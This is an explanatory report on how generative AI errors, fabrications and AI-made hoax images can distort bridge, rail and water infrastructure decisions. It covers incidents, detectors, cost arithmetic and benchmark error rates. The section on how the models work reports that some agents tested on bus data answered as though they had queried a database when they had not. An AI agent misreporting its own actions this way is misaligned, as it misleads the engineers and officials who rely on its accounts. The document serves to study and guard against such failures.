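# Preventing generative AI errors and fabrications from driving public infrastructure decisions

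## How generative models enter infrastructure decisions

Generative models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce new text, images, code or data, whereas most earlier systems only sorted or scored their inputs. Engineers and public bodies now use them to search inspection records, look up design codes, set up calculations and draft reports for bridges, railways, power grids and water systems. Some of the output is false but reads as smoothly as the rest. If nobody catches the errors, a road authority may skip a repair, approve an unsafe design or close a sound bridge. Preventing this requires some new software and a good deal of established engineering practice, such as recalculating results and inspecting structures in person.

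A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a database. An error is any false or unsuitable model output, whatever its cause. A fabrication is an error in which the model invents something, such as a code clause; it is also called a "hallucination" or "confabulation" in the technical literature. A hoax is false content that a person makes or spreads deliberately.

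Much of the announced use is still clerical. Romania's state road investment company has bought 25 licences for the LLM Claude to help it read technical documents and contracts faster, and has promised that humans will verify every decision, according to Playtech's *Autostrăzi construite cu ajutorul AI în România*. California's transport department, Caltrans, expects the first pilot projects to be in data summaries and report drafting, with staff moving from writing to reviewing.

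### One bridge, from inspection to signature

A city might own a steel road bridge that dates from the 1960s and is in fair condition. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) cites federal figures for 2025 that put 49.6% of US bridges in fair condition and 6.7% in poor condition.

Decisions about a bridge start with an inspection, which for most US bridges takes place at most 24 months after the last one. Inspectors photograph and measure the damage and write notes. A vision-language model may describe the photographs, and an LLM may draft the notes or search the old ones. Oklahoma's transport department and a consultancy spent about six months preparing 30 years of inspection data to be queried this way, according to IT Brew's *How Oklahoma Department of Transportation got 30 years of inspection records ready* (2026). The inspection team leader acts on the answers. Samsami's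 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* found no mention of AI in the US inspection standards, but the standards require a qualified leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection.

The notes feed into a condition rating, the score an inspection gives a structure or one of its parts. Engineers disagree about these scores, which is one reason for wanting to automate them. Yasuno (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, trained a vision-language model on Japanese inspection photographs and the inspectors' notes. The model describes the damage, fixed rules convert the description into one of five repair priorities, and a maintenance planner can then rank the work. According to *BridgeEQA* (2025), a full inspection also requires going through dozens of images of a whole structure, combining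 several views to judge each component, citing the images and applying a written standard.

A poor rating may lead to a structural assessment, in which an engineer works out what load the bridge can still carry. A model may pull dimensions from old drawings or write the input for a finite-element solver, software that computes forces and deflections by dividing a structure into small elements. It may also interpret test results. *Automated Interpretation of Non-Destructive Evaluation Contour Maps Using Large Language Models* (Darji, 2025) reports a pilot study in which models described maps of bridge test data, identified defects and recommended actions.

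The load-rating engineer relies on those inputs, and wrong ones can be disastrous even without AI. Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed in 2022. *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, lists three faults in the bridge's load rating: the treatment of holes and lost steel in the legs, the factor for the legs' resistance to buckling, and the thickness of the asphalt. Correct values would have cut the weight limit from 26 tons to 3, according to ENR's *NTSB Faults Maintenance, Inspection Oversight for Fern Hollow Bridge Collapse*, and the city would have had to close the bridge.

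Next the asset owner, the body responsible for the structure and its upkeep, chooses between repair, a weight limit, closure and waiting. *Revolutionizing Bridge Operation and Maintenance with LLM-based Agents* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as the greatest long-term benefit to society within a limited budget, and owners seldom aim for the best possible condition. An LLM may draft the options paper, and an agent may even recommend an option. Good information does not guarantee a good decision. In Pittsburgh, inspectors had recommended bridge maintenance and repairs, and the NTSB included the city's failure to do that work in its finding of probable cause.

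If the city decides to strengthen the bridge, the designer may ask an LLM for the relevant clause and formula, or have agents assemble the computer model of the new steelwork. A second engineer then checks the design, and the check is more independent for riskier structures. A check is independent if it does not share the sources of error of the work under review. *Calculation models*, guidance from the UK-based Institution of Structural Engineers, currently rejects using LLMs for independent checks.

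The last step is an engineer's signature. Under the US licensing doctrine of responsible charge, engineers must fully understand and control the work they sign, and must be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. By the time an engineer signs, half a dozen people may have handled a sentence that a model produced at the inspection stage.

### How the models work

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

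p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Developers fit this function to a very large body of writing. When a user asks for the shear capacity of a concrete beam, the model is likely to produce a clause number and a formula, because passages about shear capacity usually contain them. No step in the computation checks whether the clause exists in the design code, so an answer with no source looks the same as a correct one. Samsami compares the model to a probability distribution fitted to old cost records, which appears to describe cost but contains none of the records.

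Developers can add retrieval, in which software finds passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The model still produces its answer by continuing the text, so the answer can depart from the passages. The model may also answer without a lookup. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Transit Data Into More Targeted Decisions* (2026) reports that researchers in Salvador, Brazil, tested an agent for questions about bus data, and that several smaller models sometimes answered as though they had queried the database when they had not. Larger models did this less.

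A vision-language model commonly adds to a language model an image encoder, which turns a photograph into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer, which gives those numbers the same form as tokens. The model then generates text as it would from a written prompt, so a photograph that holds almost no information can still yield a fluent description. *Quantized Vision-Language Models for Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that the component was hard to identify in some close-up photographs of bridges, and the damage was hard to make out in some distant ones. The paper leaves getting the model to answer that the component is unclear for future work. Yasuno's later system has a filter that withholds the priority score when the description looks too poor to use.

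An agent runs a generative model in a loop with ordinary software. The model generates text that includes commands, the software executes them and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for analyzing beams, in which the LLM writes code and an established analysis program does the arithmetic. If the code describes the wrong beam, however, the program will accurately compute the forces in that beam instead of the intended one.

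Larger systems chain many such steps. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM splits an instruction into subtasks, chooses a tool for each (such as a damage detector for photographs or a check on sensor data), interprets the results and produces a maintenance decision. Samsami argues that the question to ask about any agent is what it may read and write. An agent that can write to the asset register can enter an error that later users will take for fact.

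### Seven kinds of error

Several of the published examples come from small or older open models. They show which mistakes can occur but are weak evidence of how often current models make them.

- An invented clause. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that LLMs often produce equations that do not exist, and tells engineers to keep the design code at hand. The same thing happens in software: in *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025), an LLM wrote code with element types that the analysis program does not have. That sort of invention at least stops the program. An invented clause in a report stops nothing.
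- A misread parameter. Liu and colleagues show an LLM that solved a beam problem with the right magnitudes and then gave a support reaction as downward when it acts upward. In another answer it split a load equally between two supports although the load stood directly over one of them.
- A unit slip. A US limit of 20 tons is about 18 metric tonnes. A model that carries the number 20 into a metric report has raised the limit by a tenth, and the figure still looks reasonable.
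- A mislabelled photograph. A model describes rust on a main girder as rust on a railing. Yasuno's rules weight each defect by the type of member, so in a system of that kind the wrong label can shift the repair priority even if the description of the rust is perfect.
- An outdated record taken as current. At Fern Hollow the asphalt was nearly twice as thick as the inspection reports indicated, the NTSB found. An LLM that quoted those reports faithfully would have repeated the mistake.
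- An omitted defect. A summary of a 60-page inspection report leaves out the one line about a hole in a girder. Omissions occur in calculations too: in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), the agent responsible for loads sometimes left out loads in the brief and sometimes added loads that were not there.
- An error passed on as settled fact. One agent misreads the span, a second builds the structural model from it, and a third reports the stresses. Samsami's point is that each agent may have a competent owner while nobody is in a position to see the error cross from one to the next. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes errors accumulating as the number of modelling steps grows, until the structural model is invalid.

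Of the seven, the outdated record and the omitted defect seem the hardest to catch by reading the output. A reviewer can look for an invented clause in the code, but an omission leaves no sentence to look up, so the reviewer has to go back to the full report or to the bridge.

### Hoaxes, and the direction of a mistake

All seven errors arise inside the organisation, from a tool that its own staff or contractors chose. Those staff or contractors can keep the question, the input files and the output, and compare them. A hoax comes from outside, like the fake picture of a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, that halted trains in 2025. The recipient has only the file and perhaps a provenance record, which is attached data on the file's origin and changes. Checking the file means tracing the sender or sending someone to the site. A hoax can also pass through the organisation's own tools.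 If a member of the public submits a fake photograph of a cracked pier and the city's vision-language model reports a cracked pier, the city has a false report even though the model described the picture correctly.

Mistakes of either origin can push a decision in two directions. An unsafe mistake leaves a real danger in place, as when a defect goes unreported. A costly one leads to work or closure that nobody needed. The warning tool in the system of Luo and colleagues shows how one wrong number can do either. It combines the probabilities of failure p₁ to pₙ over the coming intervals into a single risk:

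risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the risk exceeds a threshold, the tool recommends closing the bridge. The threshold is the value that minimises expected cost, counting reconstruction, loss of life, interrupted traffic and lost time. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% a month. The risk over 24 months is then about 2.4%, which exceeds a threshold of 1%, so the bridge closes. If a wrong input makes the monthly figure ten times too small, the calculated risk is 0.24% and the bridge stays open. An input that makes the figure too large could close a safe bridge.

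Setting every control to raise the alarm when in doubt can cause harm, because maintenance budgets are finite and an unnecessary repair on one bridge can delay one that another bridge needs. Yasuno similarly notes that scoring from poor descriptions can misdirect budgets and defer safety-critical repairs.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A control that prevents a model from inventing a clause may not prevent it from omitting a defect, so the evidence for any control has to be specific to the type of error. This evidence comes in seven forms, which can be used to answer different questions.

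| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Has this failure happened, and what followed? | How often it happens, since many cases never become public |
| Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers | How often does a given model err on a given task? | Whether an engineer would have caught the error |
| Software experiments | Does retrieval, or an external checker (software outside the model that tests its output and that the model cannot alter), reduce errors? | Performance on messy records and unusual structures |
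| Theory | What can a confidence score or a second model guarantee, and on what assumptions? | Whether the assumptions hold in practice |
| Studies of human reviewers | Do people notice false output, or does automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without verifying it, prevail? | How licensed engineers behave when their own signature is at stake |
| Field trials | Does a control work amid ordinary deadlines and staffing? | Rare, severe errors that a short trial is unlikely to meet |
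| Written rules | Who must check what, and who answers for the result? | Whether people comply, and whether the check works when they do |

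## Recorded incidents and what they show

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in northwest England. Nobody reported any damage, but a picture then spread on social media that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at about 00:30 and immediately suspended services over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that a safety team inspected the bridge and trains could run again by about 02:00. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* counts 32 delayed passenger and freight services.

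The engineers found the bridge intact, but it is less clear who made the picture and how. About two weeks later, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's precise origin was still unverified, that AI was only suspected, and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist had run the picture through an AI chatbot and identified spots that someone may have altered. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can list suspicious spots just as fluently for a genuine photograph.

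Accounts differ on whether the railway believed the picture. According to Futurism's *Train Stopping*, officials took it "at face value". In a written answer to Parliament on 22 December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said Network Rail treated it like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Under the standard procedure, response teams caution trains, suspend movements and send staff to inspect, while others check the report against what drivers have seen, CCTV, structural monitoring systems and "digital analytics".

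The two accounts suggest different remedies. If controllers were fooled, training them to spot fakes might have kept the trains running. If Hendy is right, they stopped the trains before deciding whether the picture was real, and the delay depended on how quickly someone could inspect the bridge. The timing fits either account, and Hendy was defending the railway's response. Still, the policy he describes is sensible, as the arithmetic below shows.

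### A hoax from inside the contractor's team

A case in Singapore shows how much harder a fabricated image is to deal with when an inspection cannot establish whether what it shows is real. On 20 August 2026 Ye Lin, a landscaper employed by a contractor of the national water agency, PUB, photographed the water at Pandan Reservoir and used Google's Gemini to add a crocodile. According to CNA's *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir*, he sent the picture to a colleague, who forwarded it to their supervisor, who forwarded it to a WhatsApp group that included PUB officers. The supervisor later explained that the photograph looked real and that a crocodile would have been very dangerous to the public.

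PUB could not establish whether the picture was authentic and suspended activities on the reservoir as a precaution, according to RFJ's *Singapour* (2026). An officer went to look, and the parks board hired a specialist to track the animal. They found no trace of it, but that did not prove the reservoir had no crocodile. The deception was discovered when the colleague said he had not seen the animal and a check of Ye Lin's phone found screenshots of the Gemini chat. The Straits Times' *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image* adds that Ye Lin had used the tool a second time to convince his supervisor that the first picture was real, so more pictures from the same sender are poor confirmation.

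A picture can look more official each time someone forwards it, even if no one has added any evidence. In Spokane, Washington, detectives made an AI picture of an undercover officer with an injured dog as a joke. A supervisor thought it was real and passed it to the communications staff, who released it to the press, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days*. Several people failed to notice that the officer in the picture carried what looked like a flintlock pistol. An asset owner that receives a damage photograph, even from its own contractor, should ask who took it and whether that person saw the damage.

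Many fake images of damaged infrastructure do not lead to closures. An image of a collapsing bridge in Wyoming, Michigan, was shared more than a thousand times, but police told FOX 17 that it was easy to debunk and did not prompt a flood of emergency calls (*Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns*). In China, police detained the creator of a viral fake video of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge collapsing. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* records public panic but no closure. The Lancaster picture was more believable because it appeared at most a few hours after a real earthquake.

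### Checking an outside image

An operator that receives a picture of a broken bridge has to find out whether the bridge is broken, which is a separate question from whether the picture is genuine. In November 2026 Ukraine struck the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, and viral videos showed it collapsed. *Crimea bridge strike* (Bahl, 2026) found that the videos were AI fabrications but that the bridge had suffered real damage, which an engineer would have missed by dismissing the videos without checking further.

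A site visit is the most direct check because it examines the structure itself rather than the file. It is also slow, and in an emergency cameras or sensors may give an answer sooner. Network Rail's *Rail industry's video technology strategy will help create a safer, smarter railway* lists fixed CCTV, front-facing train cameras and drones among the systems already in place. Britain's railway has more than 125,000 cameras, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2026), but the Department for Transport holds no central data on their quality, coverage or functionality. A controller therefore cannot assume that a camera shows the underside of a particular arch, especially at half past midnight in December. Sensors that record movement or strain work in the dark, but they have to be installed beforehand.

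Old photographs help expose a fake if the faker has invented the whole scene. La República's *Es falsa la imagen que muestra los trenes de Caltrain como “chatarra”* (2026) compared a viral picture of rusting, graffiti-covered trains from Caltrain, a Californian commuter railway, with the real trains. The fake had windows in the wrong places and a different arrangement of parts. The real trains were dusty and neglected, so here too the fake exaggerated a genuine problem. Bridge owners can make the same kind of comparison using their dated inspection photographs. It works less well against a picture like Ye Lin's, in which someone has altered one patch of a recent, genuine photograph, because everything else matches.

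A provenance record can sometimes show where a file came from. Typically, the camera or editing program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software checks the signature and recomputes the code, which won't match if the image has changed. A valid record thus ties the file to a particular device or program and shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It does not prove that the camera was pointed at the right bridge, or at a real bridge, because someone can photograph an image on a screen.

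These records are easy to lose, because a screenshot is a new file without the attached data. A police spokesman in the Wyoming case said a caption can be lost the same way, when someone posts a picture as a joke, someone else screenshots and crops it, and the cropped version spreads without the joke caption. Platforms can also drop the attached data when they re-encode uploads. Moise (2026), in *Valul de conținut fals creat cu IA ia amploare*, reports experts' warnings that editing can remove labels on AI-generated content.

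Watermarking instead puts a mark in the picture itself. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the pixels, and La República's fact-checkers found it in the Caltrain picture. Other marks are visible. In Cicero, New York, a man sent the police a photograph of damage to his car, which he blamed on ice falling from a patrol car, but the picture still carried a Meta AI watermark. The police also found no damage on the car and reviewed footage that showed no ice buildup on the patrol car, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). Alphonso (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Of 'Bus Stuck' On Mira-Bhayandar Flyover Viral As Real*, found a visible Gemini mark on a fake picture of a bus stuck on a flyover near Mumbai. A mark like this is good evidence that a picture is synthetic. The absence of one is very weak evidence that a picture is real, because the faker may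 have cropped the mark out or used a tool that adds none.

The remaining option is image detectors, which are classifiers trained on real and generated pictures. They score how likely a new picture is to be synthetic. Two detectors, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, gave the Caltrain picture 99%. Another rated a video of a bridge collapsing during real floods in Nepal as 100% likely to be AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026).

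A detector can give a score of 99% without being right 99 times out of 100. Fact-checkers mostly write about pictures that turn out to be fake, so their articles reveal almost nothing about how often the same tools flag genuine photographs. Ethos Risk's *Forensic Verification in Claims Investigations* warns that results vary with the generating model, resolution and file type, and that detectors cannot confirm authenticity on their own. Ethos Risk, an insurance investigations firm, has services to promote, but the warning is plausible. A railway would want to test a detector on real photographs of damaged bridges that had been sent through the same messaging apps as the pictures it receives. The railway most needs to know what share of these real photographs the detector calls fake.

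### When to stop the trains

That number matters because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a needless stop costs £50,000, and running a train over a damaged bridge costs £50 million on average. If p is the probability that the bridge is damaged, running the trains has an expected cost of p × £50 million. Stopping is cheaper whenever

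p > £50,000 / £50,000,000 = 0.1%

At this threshold the operator is willing to accept up to 999 needless stops for every justified one.

Now suppose that a picture arrives and that, before any checks, there is a 10% chance that it is genuine. Assume for the moment that the bridge is damaged only if the picture is genuine. A detector correctly flags 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. It flags this one as fake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the picture is genuine anyway is

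(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.86 ≈ 0.58%

The detector has cut the probability by a factor of about 17, but that is still nearly six times the threshold. The trains should still stop, because running them would have an expected cost of about £291,000, against £50,000 for stopping them.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Chance that the picture is genuine, before the detector | Chance after the detector flags it as fake | Expected cost of running | Cheaper choice |
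|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.30% | £649,000 | Stop |
| 10% | 0.58% | £291,000 | Stop |
| 2% | 0.11% | £54,000 | Stop, narrowly |
| 1% | 0.05% | £27,000 | Run |

A detector like this can justify running the trains only if the probability that the picture is genuine was below about 1.9% before the check. If that probability was 10%, the detector could change the decision only if it flagged fewer than about 0.86% of genuine pictures as fake while still catching 95% of the fakes.

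A second detector helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If two detectors with the same error rates both flagged the picture, and their errors were independent, the probability would drop from 0.58% to about 0.03%, and the trains could run. But a blurred, heavily compressed photograph could mislead both tools for the same reason. In the worst case, where they always err together, the probability would stay at 0.58%.

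A camera that shows the actual bridge is more useful. Suppose it misses real damage once in 100 cases and never shows damage that isn't there. If the bridge looks sound, the probability of damage falls from 10% to about 0.11%, close to break-even. Adding the detector's result lowers it to about 0.006%. These two checks are also much more likely to be independent, since one examines the file and the other examines the structure.

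The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that a bridge is sound if the picture is fake. If an earthquake has given a bridge a 0.1% chance of serious damage, the risk is already at the threshold before anyone posts a picture, and analysing the picture cannot bring it any lower. Carlisle Bridge had just been through a tremor, though a small one.

The cost figures could also be far off. A ministerial answer in Moylan's *Written Question* gives 13,921 trespass incidents on the railway in 2025/26 and an estimated delay cost of £85.5 million, or roughly £6,100 per incident. If a stop cost that much, the threshold would fall to about 0.012%, which would strengthen the case for stopping. But a suspension that delays 32 trains probably costs more than the average trespass incident.

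Repeated hoaxes would weaken the argument for stopping trains. If hundreds of fake bridge pictures arrived for every genuine one, each new picture would be less likely to be genuine, and the needless stops would add up. A rule that every picture stops the trains also lets anyone with a phone halt a railway. The best response is probably to make checking faster, for example with cameras on the most important bridges, because that shortens every needless stop without raising the chance of ignoring a real warning. CMS also raises the question of who should pay for the inspections and refunds, which the Lancaster case left open.

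### Photographs of work that nobody did

A hoax about damage usually leads to a costly mistake. A fake photograph of a completed repair is more dangerous, because it can lead to a defect being recorded as fixed when it is still there. The recorded cases so far concern parking, rubbish and small water works, but a contractor could fake a photograph of a repaired bridge joint in the same way.

A Jakarta resident reported illegal parking through the city's complaints app, JAKI. The complaint was marked resolved, with a photograph that appeared to show the street clear. *Lurah Kalisari Minta Maaf dan Sanksi Petugas yang Unggah Laporan Warga* reports that a worker from the local infrastructure team had uploaded an AI-altered picture, and received a formal warning after the resident's post about it went viral. The bureau that runs the city's final check on such evidence admitted a mistake in validation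 and said it had never before found an AI-made picture among the proofs, according to *Viral Kelurahan Kalisari Tindak Lanjut Aduan Pakai AI*. The city reopened the complaint and banned the use of AI in proof of completed work. The ban makes it easier to punish workers who break it, but validators still need a way to detect AI-altered pictures.

The people who catch these fakes are usually those who can see the site. Residents of a Moscow district who had complained about abandoned cars and rubbish received an AI-generated picture of the clean-up, but could see from their windows that the rubbish was still there, according to RIAMO's *Москвичи пожаловались на свалку у дома, а им нарисовали уборку в нейросети*. A woman in Nova Scotia who suspected that a duct-cleaning company had sent her AI-generated "after" pictures opened the furnace and found it filthy, according to Global News' *N.S.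 woman says duct-cleaning company used AI-generated photos to fake work*. The company denied wrongdoing but refunded her. Few residents can look inside a box girder or a buried water main, so for most infrastructure the owner has to send someone to check.

India's national water awards show what such spot checks can achieve. Opposition politicians alleged that officials in Khandwa district had used AI to make shallow pits look like wells in pictures on a government portal. According to the Bengali edition of the Hindustan Times, the district said that 21 AI-generated images had gone onto one portal, but that the award depended on a separate one, for which it had verified pictures of 129,046 works. The central government also rejected the allegation. IBC World News' *PIB fact check denies AI use in Water Awards* (2026) lists the government's safeguards: map coordinates, geotagged photographs,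 financial records, and independent on-site checks of at least 1% of projects.

A 1% sample is good at detecting widespread fraud but likely to miss a handful of fakes. If a large set of works contained 21 faked ones, the probability that a random 1% sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. Raising that to 95% would mean visiting about 13% of the works. An owner with limited staff would do better to concentrate visits on the repairs whose failure would hurt people and, for the rest, to require signed photographs from an app it controls. Provenance records are more useful for these photographs than for pictures from strangers, because the owner can require the records in the contract and reject files without them.

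### Invented references and a costly recommendation

Models' own fabrications also reach official papers, and the best-documented ones are references. iAfrica collects several cases:

- Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had led to errors in the citations of a report for Australia's employment department. It corrected the report and refunded part of the fee.
- ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained AI-fabricated sources. Researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one of them, or about 5%.
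- South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after a civil rights group identified at least six fabricated sources among the 67 in the bibliography. The minister called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation".

In a similar case from construction, a staffing subcontractor suing the engineering company Fluor admitted using generative AI on a brief that allegedly included an invented quotation from a Texas Supreme Court decision, according to Mondaq's *Fake AI Citations Strike In A Construction Lawsuit*. An invented source is the same kind of error as an invented design clause, even though legal briefs and policy papers are quite different from bridge reports. The organisations that produced these documents had the staff to check them, and references are among the easiest parts of a document to verify. A consultancy that delivers a report without anyone looking up the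 footnotes could plausibly also fail to check a factor taken from a design code.

The desalination company Waterline Development says it consulted LLMs, including ChatGPT and Grok, when choosing an electrode material for its process. The models combined figures from different papers and fields, such as the lifespan of a carbon electrode in a capacitor, into a plausible recommendation. The company spent four months and $200,000 establishing that the material would not work past pilot scale, according to its account in Briefly's *Water company spins out homegrown AI after LLMs failed it*. The material conducted poorly, retained water that interfered with ion removal, and did not last. Cast carbon electrodes would have been better.

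Each figure may have been true of the device in its original paper, so checking the sources one by one might not have exposed the problem. Someone had to ask whether a capacitor electrode ages the same way in salt water. Physical testing caught the error before the company built anything at full scale. *Water startup forced to build own AI after models cost $200k* (2026) reports that Waterline went on to build Rozum, a system that runs several models in parallel and verifies their answers. The account deserves some caution because an expensive failure by rival products helps Waterline promote its own. The article also doesn't make clear how much of the loss was due to the models and how much to the decision to rely on them for so long.

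### Why incidents give no error rate

An error rate requires a count of errors and a count of the occasions on which an error could have occurred. Incident reports count errors poorly and usually don't count the occasions at all. Jakarta is unusual in having both numbers, with one known fake and more than 62,571 complaints from January to March 2026, according to *Warganet Kesal, Adukan Parkir Liar di Aplikasi JAKI Malah Dibalas AI*. The resulting rate of about one in 60,000 may be too low, because nobody knows how many fakes the validators missed. They missed the known one, which came to light only because an annoyed resident posted about it. The 5% rate of bad footnotes in the ENISA report is misleadingly high as a guide to other reports, because this one became news for its bad footnotes.

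Counting incidents is unreliable. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups press articles by event and labels them. Its entry on Lancaster, *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*, lists 11 articles about the same picture. The monitor labels ten of them AI incidents, including a Yahoo article with the same headline as the BBC's. It labels the BBC's article "complementary information", on the grounds that a chatbot had helped to analyse the image. A researcher who counted articles would record ten or eleven incidents instead of one.

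The record is also skewed towards mistakes that are easy to see. Passengers notice a stopped train within minutes, and a newspaper can photograph the undamaged bridge the next morning. If an LLM leaves a defect out of an inspection summary, the omission may go unnoticed for years, and if a colleague catches it, the correction probably won't be made public. Public incidents therefore overrepresent needless closures and embarrassing footnotes relative to missed repairs, which are more dangerous.

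None of these cases traces a structural failure to a generative model, but this is weak evidence that models have never contributed to one. After the Fern Hollow collapse, investigators could show from the load rating that its inputs were wrong. Showing that an LLM had supplied a wrong input would also have required the prompts and outputs, which an engineer may not have kept. A wrong calculation can also go unnoticed for years before a heavy load or a hard winter exposes it. Owners could make such cases traceable by storing the model's output with the calculation. To learn how often their models err, they would have to check a random sample of outputs, including those nobody has complained about, against the original records or the structure.

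## Measured error rates on infrastructure tasks

Benchmarks count every attempt, including the failures that incident reports miss. Scores vary widely between tasks. The best current model correctly answers more than nine in ten questions about a clean bridge drawing, but gets fewer than half of the new values right when revising a drawing. In all the results below, no external checker or human reviewer corrected the models' answers.

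### Questions about design codes

*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 4,800 questions in Chinese. Engineers wrote most of the questions from building codes and internal documents and took others from licensing exams. Senior colleagues reviewed the questions. Every question in the tasks below had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

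| Task | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Match a definition to its technical term | 95% | 99% |
| Name the code that a passage comes from | 64% | 87% |
| Interpret a written provision | 54% | 84% |
| Interpret a table in a code | 35% | 63% |
| Make a design decision that depends on a table | 33% | 54% |
| Find why a design breaks the code, if it does | 8% | 52% |

Codes put many of their limits in tables, such as how heavily a designer may load a wall in an earthquake zone. The nine models averaged 45% and 41% on the two table tasks. When experts wrote out the relevant table in sentences and included it with the question, the averages rose to 99% and 87%. The models had mostly lacked the tables' contents, which they could use once provided.

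Liang and colleagues also describe a model that gave the right seismic grade for a building when asked directly, but consistently got it wrong when writing a full design proposal. An engineer who tests a model with a few direct questions may therefore overestimate the accuracy of its reports.

These nine models are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models. A more recent paper, *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards* (Samsami and Sayed, 2026), tested three small models that a road agency could afford to give to all its inspectors: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In June and July 2026, the models answered 70 questions about seven documents from Connecticut's transport department and two federal agencies. Without the documents, 56% to 64% of their answers were factually unacceptable, which the paper defines as scoring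 1 or 2 out of 5 for accuracy.

A larger model marked the answers. A licensed engineer who re-marked 75 of them without knowing which model wrote each one was on average 0.41 points more lenient, so the failure rate may be somewhat too high. The failure rate also includes refusals. One model gave the diameter of a fall-protection cable as 5/8 inch when the drawings specify 3/8, and received the same mark as a model that said it could not see the drawings. An inspector who believed the wrong diameter might reject a correct cable, whereas a refusal would only send the inspector to the drawings. According to the paper, the models rarely declined to answer, but all three models did so in one of its three worked examples. The fabrication rate is therefore lower than the failure rate of 56% to 64%, though it is unclear by how much.

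The models scored lowest on documents that few people outside the project had seen. They averaged 3.82 out of 5 on a federal safety quiz and 1.70 on the drawings for one Connecticut bridge. A newer model would probably do better on the quiz, but no model has access to the contents of an unpublished drawing unless someone provides it.

### Mechanics problems, and getting them right every time

Textbook mechanics is a fairer test of unaided models because the question contains everything they need. *SoM-1K* (2025) tested models on about a thousand strength-of-materials problems with diagrams and found persistent errors in both reading the diagrams and doing the calculations. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write code for structural analysis in 33 tasks at the level of a first graduate course. In a typical task, the model writes a function that computes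 the stiffness of a single element, and software compares the function's output with that of a correct version.

Each model attempted every task five times. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of those tested, solved 30 of the 33 tasks at least once and 26 of them all five times. This gap is the reason to distinguish accuracy, the share of all attempts that are right, from reliability, the share of tasks that the model gets right on every attempt. Gemini's reliability over five attempts was 26/33, or 79%. Its accuracy must have been between 81% and 88%, since it solved another four tasks between one and four times each.

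Two models can have the same accuracy but different reliability, meaning the share of problems they solve on every attempt. Suppose model A always solves the same nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth, while model B has a 90% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both are 90% accurate, but over five attempts A's reliability is 90% and B's is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An owner can find out which kind of problem A fails on and give that work to someone else, but B can fail on any kind. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to A. If its errors had been random, its 85% accuracy would have meant solving only 44% of tasks on all five attempts, and it solved more than that.

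An asset owner needs both measures. Accuracy predicts how many wrong results a year's work will contain. Reliability matters when engineers repeat an assessment, as they do after each inspection of a deteriorating bridge. An unreliable model might report a loss of strength when nothing on the bridge has changed, or miss a real loss. Running the same problem several times will expose some of these errors because the answers will differ. It may not expose an error the model makes every time, and Gemini failed three of the 33 tasks on all five attempts.

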